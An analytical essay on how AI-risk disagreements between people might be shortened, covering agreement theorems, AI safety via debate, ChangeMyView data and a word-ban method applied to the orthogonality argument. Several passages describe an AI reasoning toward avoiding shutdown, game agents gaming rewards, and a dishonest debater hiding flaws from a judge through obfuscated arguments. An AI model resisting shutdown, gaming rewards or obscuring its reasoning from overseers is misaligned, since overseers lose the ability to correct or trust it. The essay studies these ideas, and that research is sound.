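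| "That's only a thought experiment", or "Today's systems tell us nothing" | Different standards of evidence | Each person names a result that they would accept as evidence |
| "So you want to ban it?" | Different norms of discussion | Say what you aren't proposing, then ask about the claim by itself |
| "Fine, you're right about that", with no change in the overall view | Many independent arguments | List the others and ask which one matters most |
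| An accurate account of your view, then "and I still think you're wrong" | A real difference of judgement | Stop explaining and look for a question whose answer would change somebody's mind |
| A verdict on a premise that changes once the conclusion is in view | Interest or group loyalty | Judge the premises separately, before discussing what follows from them |

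## Estimating how many exchanges a dispute will take

We can estimate the length of a dispute only roughly, by multiplying the number of premises argued over by the objections to each and the exchanges needed to settle each objection. Suppose, for illustration, that a case for AI risk has six premises, a critic has two objections to each, and each objection takes three exchanges to settle. The whole argument takes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 exchanges. If the two people really disagree about only one premise, and find it before they start, they need six.

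Finding out which premises are contested takes perhaps one exchange, in which each person marks the six premises as likely or unlikely and they compare lists. This saves fewer exchanges when more premises are contested. With four contested premises the argument takes 24 exchanges, and with all six contested it saves none.

The count goes up when objections draw a correction instead of an answer. If half of all exchanges go this way, each useful exchange takes two attempts on average, so 36 exchanges become 72 and six become 12. If three in four go this way, 36 become 144 and six become 24.

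Misfires prolong a dispute more when correcting them brings out a premise that nobody had listed, because the new premise attracts objections of its own. If each premise draws two objections, and one objection in three brings out a new premise, then each premise produces two-thirds of a new one on average. The new premises produce others at the same rate, so the original six grow to an average of 18, and the argument takes 108 exchanges even if nothing else goes wrong. If one objection in two brings out a new premise, each premise produces another on average and the expected length is infinite, though real arguments stop because people get tired.

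### What the agreement theorems promise

Economists and computer scientists have asked how long a conversation has to be when nobody misunderstands anything. Their theorems are about idealised people called Bayesians, who start with a probability for every possible state of the world (the prior) and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn things (the result is the posterior).

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two such people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Neither has to know the other's evidence. But the theorem applies only once the posteriors are common knowledge, which they aren't when two people have just met.

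*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a conversation in which two people take turns announcing a probability, each updating on what the other announced, until neither changes. In this model, they always end with the same number. However, for any number n, there is a case in which they repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. They are still learning during those steps, because each repetition rules out evidence that would have made the other person change their number by then. So two people can be making progress even when neither is changing their stated probability.

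Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also found that two people can agree without reaching the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. For example, two people each toss a coin and see only their own. Asked for the chance that the coins match, both say 50 per cent, and hearing the other's answer gives neither a reason to change it. If either said "heads", the other would know whether the coins match. Such cases are mathematically rare, because an exact probability usually reveals the evidence behind it. If only one set of facts would lead you to say 0.6183, anyone who knows that can work out the facts from the number. But people say "about 60 per cent", which reveals much less.

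In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two honest people with a common prior can agree without an absurdly long conversation. He had begun with the suspicion that the length of the conversation was what kept honest people from agreeing. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the gap they will tolerate between their two estimates and δ is the maximum chance that they fail to get that close.

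Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and would be satisfied with a three-in-four chance of getting within 25 percentage points of each other. Both ε and δ are then ¼, so the bound is 1/(¼ × 1/16) = 64 messages, or 32 exchanges of an announcement and a reply. For a 90 per cent chance of getting within ten points, the bound rises to 1,000 messages. Aaronson remarks that the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could meet even the first target on global warming after an hour's talk.

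The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows. To prove it, Aaronson squares each person's estimate and averages the result over every state of the world that the prior allows. As long as the two are too far apart, each message leaves the listener's average more than δε² above the speaker's. They take turns, so the average rises with each message, but it can't exceed 1 because the estimates are probabilities. With ε and δ both at ¼, each message adds more than 1/64, so the two need at most 64 messages to get close enough.

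Many conversations need far fewer. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice knows x and Bob knows y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they want to estimate (2x + y)/3. Suppose x is 1 and y is 0, so the answer is 2/3. Alice doesn't know y, so she uses its average, ½, and announces 5/6. Bob can tell that x is 1, because otherwise she would have said 1/6, and he announces 2/3. Alice then knows that y is 0, and agrees. One exchange was enough, but both had to speak, because if only Alice had spoken, she would have stayed at 5/6 while Bob was at 2/3.

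Trading verdicts can also be slow. Aaronson constructed a case in which each announcement settles one disagreement and opens another, so the two people keep disagreeing for almost 1/ε² messages. The same case takes only two messages if each person sends several pieces of evidence at once, with more random noise added to the later ones. People can't reproduce the noise in a real dispute, but they can still give several reasons at once.

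Agreeing only on what to do may take even fewer exchanges. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) limits the number of rounds a person and a computer model need when discussing a question with d possible outcomes. If they exchange probabilities for all the outcomes, they need at most 3d/(ε²δ) rounds, which is 1,920 for ten outcomes with ε and δ at ¼. If the person names only the action they would take, the limit is 3/(2εδ) + 1, or 25 for the same ε and δ, however many outcomes there are. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in the second case ε measures how good the actions are. Still, two people who want to choose a policy together may not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe first.

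### Which assumptions real disputants break

Another of Aaronson's examples shows how far these theorems are from an ordinary argument. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it's 90 per cent. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. He might say 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 10 or 15 out of politeness. Few people start an argument about AI risk with that expectation, and those who don't shouldn't count on the 64 messages being enough.

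Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and this is the first of its assumptions to fail. Dai thought his remaining disagreement with Ngo was about priors, and if he was right, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Some people argue that everyone should have the same prior. If a teacher or a career made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before that influence, and their apparent priors are really posteriors from different experiences. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson trace the difference back until it would have to be in DNA, and it seems odd to trust an opinion you would reverse if you had different genes. Aaronson took the argument seriously but rejected the common prior. He says five-year-olds at Sunday school aren't updating a shared prior over all possible religions, because the lessons help form their prior. He also thinks you can work out what you would believe with someone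 else's prior without having a reason to adopt it.

The other assumption is that both people understand the messages in the same way. This is easy to miss because it is part of having a common prior. As Aaronson points out, two people with a common prior would assign the same probabilities to every reading of an ambiguous sentence. Each person also has to know what the other would say in every possible situation, or neither could learn anything from the announcements. Suppose Alice says "10 per cent" and means human extinction, while Bob takes her to mean any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He will draw the wrong conclusion about her evidence, and she will then misread his reply. They could even arrive at the same number and believe they agree, though they are estimating the probability of different outcomes.

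Two people can agree on a wrong estimate. If both ignored their evidence and said 50 per cent, they would agree before exchanging any messages. One of the open questions in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is when the estimate two people agree on is approximately correct.

### More people and more questions

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2026, first posted in February 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior and allows for more participants and more questions. The paper is about how people and AI systems might come to agree on objectives, but the mathematics applies to any group of Bayesians. In the model, N participants have to agree, pair by pair, on M questions. D is the number of states of the world that bear on a question, and ν measures how far apart the participants' priors are and is zero when they share one.

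| Conditions | Communication needed |
|---|---|
| Any procedure, in the worst case | At least of order MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| The participants' beliefs end up closer together than they started | At least of order MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| The participants first build a common prior, and each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor | At least of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Fully rational participants, using Nayebi's own procedure | At most of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

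The number of exchanges rises in proportion to the number of questions, so thirty questions take about thirty times as many exchanges as one. It also rises with the square of the number of people, because every pair has to agree, so going from two people to ten multiplies it by 25. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a plain-language summary of his work, Nayebi says that it often doesn't have to grow this fast, because AI systems have to agree with people but not with one another. The same is true of ten readers who each want to reach agreement with an author but don't need to agree among themselves.

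D can be enormous, since twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million possible states of the world. But in the third bound D is multiplied by ν, which is zero when the participants share a prior, so a large D raises that bound only when their priors differ.

These results can't be converted into a number of exchanges. "Of order" leaves out a constant, and the lower bounds are for questions constructed to be hard, so an ordinary dispute could take far fewer exchanges. It could also take far more, because Nayebi kept the assumption that everyone knows how to interpret everyone else's messages.

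### Why some exchanges are worth having

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation*, posted on Facebook in December 2016, argues that the prospect of further exchanges keeps people careful. This report has so far treated every exchange only as a drawback. The four layers are a thesis, a critique, a response to the critique, and a counter-response. Most people accept that authors get careless when they expect no critics. Yudkowsky adds that critics get careless when they expect no response, and so do responders when they know the critic won't reply.

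One of his examples is the dispute over molecular nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler wrote technical work on machines that would build things atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a mechanical arm made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler's side answered that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, show the problem isn't fundamental. Smalley replied that biology can't work with the materials used in technology. His reply counts as a fourth layer, but it doesn't answer the point about ribosomes, and some readers suspect he had never read Drexler's main technical book.

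The fourth layer was more useful in a dispute over psychological priming. In 1996 John Bargh and his colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after a puzzle with words about old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues found no such effect when the experimenters didn't know what to expect, but found one when they expected slower walking. Bargh answered that Doyen's team had used too many words about old age, which could destroy the effect. His critics replied that a robust effect shouldn't depend on such a small change. If the dispute had stopped at Bargh's answer, readers would have had no reason to question his plausible explanation for the failed replication.

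Yudkowsky offered only anecdotes as evidence. It also isn't obvious why four layers should be enough, since the fourth gets no reply and could be as careless as an unanswered first. One suggestion is that people can't think many moves ahead in an argument, so three more layers feel like an endless number. And if critics are careful because they expect a reply, a reply doesn't have to come every time, as long as they think one is likely.

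A critique and its response make one exchange, and the counter-response begins a second. On Yudkowsky's view, then, cutting the illustration from three exchanges per objection to one would save time but weaken the argument. Ngo's four objections to Dai's post on economies of scale got no response, so that discussion stopped at the second layer.

Dai has commented that Yudkowsky's post and a 2018 paper about debates between AI systems probably influenced his own 2019 essay on metaphilosophy. He noticed that both emphasise how much a large or unlimited number of rounds can achieve, and wondered whether the post had influenced the paper. This may help explain why Dai was more willing than Ngo to go back and forth. Someone can value long arguments as much as Dai does and still want to cut the exchanges in which one side only corrects the other's reading.

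### Following one path through the argument

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each gains from exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to examine everything.

In one version, the first debater supports its claim with several smaller claims. The opponent picks the one it thinks is false, the first debater breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. If each claim has six parts and they go down three levels, there are 6³ = 216 small claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one. This works because a false claim must have at least one false part, so an opponent who can always find it will lead the judge to an error.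 Each level narrows six claims to one, just as finding the one contested premise among six does.

Nayebi points out that the theory relies on a human judge who is correct and unbiased. Two people arguing on a forum usually have no judge. Even with a perfect judge, the opponent has to know which part of the argument is false.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this with what they called obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses their example of prime numbers, in which the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and makes a separate claim for each, that it contains no factor. The opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, so at least one of the 100 claims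 must be false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do. If only one range contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a 99 per cent chance of picking a true claim and losing the debate. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Ngo was in much the same position with Dai's arguments, since he suspected that some step failed but couldn't tell which. In an ordinary debate, a critic who says this appears to have lost. The critic may still be right, but may also have had the same suspicion just as often about sound arguments.

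*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the opponent, now called the estimator, give a probability for each claim instead of picking the false one. The other debater, the prover, can win only by showing that some of those probabilities are wrong. In the example, the estimator gives each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't tell the false claim from the others, so it can't improve on those probabilities. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the estimator's probability will be off by at most 1/100², or one in 10,000.

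A 99 per cent chance that each of the 100 claims is true gives the main claim little support. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates, so an honest prover can't use it for a long proof in which every step is essential.

People can use the idea without the mathematics. A critic who can't find the flaw in an argument can say, "I'd give each of your steps a 90 per cent chance of being right, and there are ten of them." The author can then answer by showing that some steps are more likely to be right than that, or that the conclusion doesn't depend on all ten.

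### What happened on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain why they hold it and invite others to change their mind. When a challenger succeeds, the poster awards a "delta" and says what changed. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions, dating from January 2013 to August 2015. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, still uses the same collection.

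In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, Tan and colleagues counted how many times a challenger replied in a conversation with only the poster. The chance of a delta was higher with some back-and-forth but very low with a lot of it. At five replies, one conversation in about 3,000 succeeded. At six or more, none of 129 did.

A challenger who wins early has no need to go on, so the long conversations are the ones in which earlier attempts to persuade failed. These figures are therefore not good evidence for a rule to stop after four exchanges. Tan and colleagues suggest that a long conversation can be a sign of "futile insistence", but they don't claim that any of their findings are causal.

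Suppose half of posters are open to persuasion, and each reply has a 40 per cent chance of convincing them, while nothing convinces the other half. The first reply succeeds 20 per cent of the time. After four failures, only about 11 per cent of the remaining posters are open to persuasion, so the fifth reply succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, even though the replies are no worse. But 5 per cent is still far more than one in 3,000, so this kind of sorting would have to be much stronger to explain the whole drop.

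The way Reddit displays comments may account for some of the rest. Its standard page shows about ten levels of replies and puts deeper ones behind a link. A challenger's fifth reply is on the ninth level, the poster's answer is on the tenth, and the automatic confirmation of a delta is on the eleventh. If the researchers' data lacked many of the hidden comments, they would have lacked these successes in particular, which would also help explain why the number of conversations falls from about 3,000 to 129 in one step. This is a guess, and the data do include some conversations more than ten comments deep.

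Even if the drop is real, a delta shows only that the poster changed their mind at the time. The topics also include speed limits and pension schemes, whereas an argument with a long inferential distance might need more than five replies to reach the first real objection.

In conversations with two to four replies, a single challenger succeeded more often than several did, possibly because the several added little or contradicted one another. The feature of a challenger's wording that best predicted success was how little it overlapped with the wording of the original post. That would make sense if people change their minds when they meet a consideration they hadn't thought of, rather than when someone goes back over their own points.

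Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post whether anyone would change the poster's mind. People who read pairs of posts did no better than chance. A statistical model scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This suggests that a person deciding whether to start an argument can't learn much about the other side's openness from their post, even if it contains several paragraphs of reasoning.

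### A trial before the full argument

A short trial is probably a better guide: the two people agree on four exchanges, count how many make no progress, and raise their estimate in proportion. At three exchanges each, Ngo's four objections to the post on economies of scale would take 12, which happens to match his own forecast of a dozen or more for one argument. If two of the first four exchanges made no progress, the estimate would double to 24, and they could decide whether the post was worth that many.

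The estimate covers only the time needed to answer the objections. The two people may still disagree afterwards, as the forecasters did after spending many hours discussing AI risk. The estimate also requires the critic to have objections to count, so nobody can make one for the post on metaphilosophy until somebody explains to Ngo what "metaphilosophy" means.

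## Settling what the disputed words mean

Asking Dai to define "metaphilosophy" may not work, because people often can't define words that they use well. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, even though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that Ishmael and the biologist Linnaeus could agree on the facts about whales and still argue over "fish", without either having a clear definition of the word.

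Chalmers therefore recommends the "method of elimination", in which the two people stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, a February 2008 forum post. He took the name from the party game Taboo, in which a player might have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "bat", "hit" or "pitch".

### The word ban, step by step

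The two people first list the words the conclusion depends on. In "superintelligent AI would be out of human control, so it poses an existential risk", those words include "superintelligent", "control" and "existential risk". A word belongs on the list if another reasonable meaning could make the claim false or mean that the conclusion no longer follows.

Next they ban one of these words, along with its synonyms, and each person restates the claim without it. Yudkowsky's example is the question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and neither has any reason to object to the other's claim. Yudkowsky also warns against inventing a replacement word. Each person should instead describe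 what somebody could observe, or how the thing works inside.

After agreeing not to use the disputed word, the two sides look for a sentence that they still disagree about. Chalmers compares arguments over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer with arguments over whether Pluto is a planet. Without the word "murderer", people can still disagree about whether Simpson attacked his ex-wife with a knife, but without the word "planet", they may have nothing left to dispute.

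The sentence they find has to be part of the original dispute. Chalmers's rough test is whether two reasonable people would agree on the original claim if they agreed that the sentence was true, and also if they agreed that it was false. Suppose two people arguing about whether AI is dangerous discover that they also disagree about whether the head of some AI company is honest. If settling that would bring them no closer to agreeing about the danger, they should set it aside.

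If a sentence passes the test, they argue about that sentence, and repeat the ban if it contains another suspicious word. If they can't find such a sentence, the dispute was probably verbal, and they can agree on separate terms. Chalmers does this by adding subscripts to the disputed word, a special case of his method that he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. They can call the first ability "freedom₁" and the second "freedom₂". They may then find that they agree about how valuable each ability is and have nothing more to argue about. Or they may disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible, which is a real dispute and a much clearer one than "what is freedom?"

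Subscripts are new words, which Yudkowsky advises against, but they do no harm once both people have agreed on the description each one stands for. Before that, a new word can hide the same confusion as the old one. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss's gentler approach was to keep the disputed word and make it more precise, possibly in several incompatible ways. That suits a word like "intelligence", which people aren't going to give up.

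Banning a word can also expose disagreement among people who think they agree. Yudkowsky guessed that if you asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and believe they agreed with one another. If they had to describe what they expected to see, without using words like "computers" or "think", their descriptions might be quite different. People seldom check the points they agree on, so it's worth trying the ban on a few of those too.

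The result holds only for the two people who did the exercise. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair and a real one between another. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people who decide a dispute is merely verbal ought to declare it over, so a wrong decision leaves a real disagreement unresolved. Chalmers treats the failure to find a sentence only as evidence that the dispute is verbal, and it's sensible to let both people try again before giving up.

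There is little evidence that the method works. Yudkowsky says it works far better than defining terms, but that's his own opinion, and Chalmers argues from examples. A better test is to try it on a published argument about AI that people have attacked and defended.

### "Intelligence" in the argument for AI risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2012: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which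 turns the whole world into them, including the people. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. When he explains the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, the ability to find good ways of reaching whatever goal you have. Müller and Cannon mark the two meanings with subscripts, much as Chalmers suggests, writing *g* for general intelligence and *i* for instrumental. They think that each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but that the conclusion then doesn't follow. The fault is the same as in "feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark".

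They argue that using one meaning throughout doesn't fix the problem, whichever meaning is chosen. If "intelligence" always means general intelligence, a system that exceeds people in virtually every domain ought to be able to reflect on its goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them, as people can. It might then decide that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

Now suppose "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person, has plenty of it within those games but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program like this would have to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system capable of that reasoning should also be able to consider whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved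 Go program and list thoughts that the standard argument seems to allow it, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and thoughts that the argument seems to rule out, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They see no reason why the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

### Why "intelligence" wasn't the real problem

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the best published reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write better ethics papers than any philosopher, and correctly answer anyone who asked what it ought to do, without caring about morality. It could reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it.

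Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why in more detail. An AI that is considering whether to swap its goal of making paperclips for protecting ecosystems needs a standard for comparing the two. Its standard is still the number of paperclips, because it hasn't changed its goal yet, and by that standard it should usually keep the goal it has. Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to protecting ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

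Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the word "accessible", which Müller and Cannon use for the thoughts that a system can have. It could mean that the system can consider a sentence or that it can come to accept it. A very intelligent system can easily consider the sentence "the moon is made of green cheese", but it is too intelligent to accept it. In the same way, the Go program could consider whether some things matter more than Go and answer no.

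If we ban "intelligence" and describe the system by what it can do, the argument looks like this:

| | With the word | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity claim | People may well build superintelligent AI, and they couldn't control it | People may well build a system that does better than they do at almost everything, including moral reasoning, and they couldn't stop it |
| Orthogonality thesis | Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | Such a system could be trying to bring about almost any outcome |
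| Conclusion | Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk | Such a system could be trying to bring about an outcome in which everybody dies, and people couldn't stop it |

The conclusion now follows, because "such a system" means the same thing in every row, so the charge that the argument is invalid fails. But Müller and Cannon can still doubt that the restated orthogonality thesis is true, because a system better than us at moral reasoning might not go on pursuing a terrible outcome. Whether it would is an old question in philosophy. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) puts Bostrom on the same side as David Hume, who held that skill in reasoning is compatible with any final end. Derek Parfit and Peter Singer are on the other side, hoping that the capacity to reason might lead to moral insight.

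Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. One of Dung's two answers is that a person's final goals might be basic drives, such as the drives to breathe and eat, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat. And if we say that any goal a person abandons was never final, no human example could count against the thesis.

His other answer is better. Most leading AI systems go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward the designers have specified. The same methods can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, even a silly one. Systems that learn to play video games sometimes go round in circles collecting points for ever instead of playing properly. Dung admits that nobody knows whether almost any reward could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex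 tasks in the real world, and perhaps only some rewards would.

Dung says that to undermine the thesis, a critic must show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes roughly this kind of case. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That's a reasonable account of animals, but it doesn't show that intelligence leads to morality. Wasps learn what they need to know, and they still prey on caterpillars. An AI system's learning might likewise depend on its values without those values being good for us.

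Other words besides "intelligence" caused trouble too. Cannon asked for criticism of the paper on LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One commenter read "would be out of human control" as "would definitely be", and said that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. One of the two authors confirmed that they had meant "definitely", and conceded that the argument might not need it. The same commenter asked what "overall utility" meant. It meant the balance of pleasure over pain, although elsewhere in the paper an agent's "utility" is whatever it values given its goal.

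That reply also revealed a more important difference. The author interpreted the orthogonality thesis as implying that a system can't even consider whether more pleasure is better than less. Another commenter answered that the thesis doesn't imply this, because agents can consider any proposition but may not be motivated by it. Dung made the same point three years later. Müller and Cannon had devoted a whole paper to the meaning of "intelligence", but most of their disagreement with their critics was about the meaning of "orthogonality thesis".

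The restated argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who worry about AI exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the modest claim that harmful goals are possible and then going on as if they had shown something stronger. Häggström, replying to a different doubt, says that a risk is just a non-zero probability, so his uncertainty about morality doesn't refute the argument. That's true, but few people would change their plans for a probability of one in a billion. He bases his own estimate, close to 10 per cent over the next hundred years, on a whole book of other reasons.

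### What "metaphilosophy" leaves behind

Most of Dai's 2019 essay on metaphilosophy had seemed to Ngo to apply even to chess. Dai was still using the word in 2023, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, but by then he was mainly asking why almost nobody else was interested. He writes that his interest in science at 10 led him to the philosophy of science at 15, probability theory at 20, and decision theory, the study of how to choose well, at 25. By 35 he was asking what philosophers are doing when they come up with something like decision theory, and it looked to him as if "all roads lead to metaphilosophy".

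One commenter took this as a bad sign. The commenter wrote that the concept was "so hopelessly broad" that you reach it by definition if you think hard enough about any problem, and that people whose categories contain everything are usually confused. The commenter also doubted that the word refers to anything coherent, and suggested that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences.

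Dai has since linked the idea to narrower worries. In 2025 he warned against home-made metaethics, meaning one's own theories about what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the "wisdom" of the leading systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, maths and science.

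To apply the ban properly, we have to drop "metaphilosophy", "philosophy" and "wisdom", and also "solve", since Ngo had asked what solving metaphilosophy would mean. Dai might not accept every word of this restatement, but the next three sentences seem to cover most of his worry. AI systems may become very good at work that somebody can check, such as coding, while remaining bad at questions whose answers nobody knows how to check, such as what would make the far future worth having. People will rely on them for both. If people act on bad answers to questions of the second kind, the damage could be permanent.

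People plainly disagree about this, so the dispute is about more than words. Dai's 2023 post reports the views of four unnamed people he knows. One expects the first AGI to gain a big lead and thinks that, if aligned, it can quickly copy human minds onto computers and leave such questions to the copies. Another thinks it won't be very hard to make AI systems competent at philosophy and has an unpublished idea for doing so, but is too busy to discuss it. Both would reject some part of the restated worry. A third agrees the problem is important and neglected, but feels better suited to intent alignment. The fourth keeps the subject in the back of their mind. Someone could hold any of these views without defining metaphilosophy.

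The restatement also deals with the complaint about breadth. Chess no longer counts, because you can check a move by playing on and seeing who wins. The doubt about correct answers remains, since some of these questions may have no right answer, only answers that people happen to endorse. Dai replied that this was definitely possible and that he wished more people were studying it. Another commenter argued that it would make the work more urgent, since people would have to decide which approaches they endorse before handing the questions to something smarter. That seems right, because if there is no correct answer to discover, a more capable AI system won't correct a bad choice.

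The first commenter also objected that people get lost in long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their reasoning against reality. They expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify and who had done it successfully before. The commenter mentioned better practical decisions and a clearer sense of their own values, but didn't name a philosophical question that anybody had settled this way.

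Even with the ban, we don't know how to measure ability at questions whose answers nobody can check. Until somebody finds a way, a narrower version of Ngo's question about what it would mean to solve metaphilosophy remains: how would we know that an AI system had become good enough? Researchers might be able to test this partially by checking whether a system changes its answer when they reword the question, or whether it finds the flaws that experts have already found in famous arguments. A system that failed would be bad at this kind of work, but a bad system might also pass.

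### "AGI" and "alignment"

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* says AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds human-level intelligence across different domains. Two people can accept this definition and still disagree about how many domains the system has to cover, and whether it has to match an average adult or the best specialist. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that standard, a system could pass every written exam and still not be AGI, because much paid work involves physical labor.

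If both sides stop using the word "AGI", the question "will we have AGI by 2030?" becomes several questions with different answers. One is whether a firm will be able to leave its accounts to an AI system with nobody checking them. Another is whether a system will be able to run a research project for a year. For an argument about danger, the useful questions are whether a system can plan, persuade people and avoid being shut down. Dung mentions in a footnote that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. So a critic who proves that a system isn't AGI hasn't shown whether it is safe.

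"Alignment" also has two meanings. A system has alignment₁ if it does what its operator wants, and alignment₂ if its actions turn out well for humanity. In the discussion of his 2023 post, Dai said that, speaking selfishly, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by AI that is aligned "in some narrow technical sense" than of everybody dying. He was talking about alignment₁ without alignment₂. Someone who replies that aligned AI couldn't produce a dystopia is talking about alignment₂, so they haven't disagreed with him.

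The commenter who thought the work was urgent noticed that people could easily switch between the two meanings. You could define even "intent alignment" broadly enough to include the questions that worry Dai. The commenter suspected that people would use the broad meaning to make their research sound important and the narrow one when asked what they were working on.

### Words that resist the ban

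Sometimes people are fighting over the word itself. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy and art "essentially contested". People keep arguing about how to use these words properly, and each side thinks its own use is right. Giving each side its own term, "democracy₁" and "democracy₂", doesn't help, because both want the plain word and the approval that goes with it.

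"Safe" and "aligned" have become words of this kind. A company that calls its model safe wants people to trust it, so it won't accept "safe₁" instead. Chalmers makes a similar point about "torture" and "terrorism", where a community can change how people feel about an act by applying the word to it. He also mentions laws and contracts. If a contract gives one company new rights on the day another company builds AGI, the lawyers can't settle a dispute by agreeing to use a separate term for each meaning of "AGI". They need to know which meaning applies in the contract.

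Sometimes banning a word leaves people with no other way to express their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who stopped using it might be unable to express a moral disagreement, but that wouldn't make the disagreement verbal. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only the most basic concepts.

The dispute over the orthogonality thesis may come down to a word that can't be explained in other words. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has "negative utility". Häggström replaces this phrase first with "leads to more violations of the Ten Commandments" and then with a claim about total pleasure and suffering. He says a superintelligent Go program could accept either sentence and answer that it only cares about Go. But a moral realist, who believes that some things are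 wrong whatever anybody thinks, could object that neither replacement captures the meaning of "bad". If the realist can't express that meaning in other words, we can't find out whether the two sides really disagree by banning the word, and they'll have to find out some other way.

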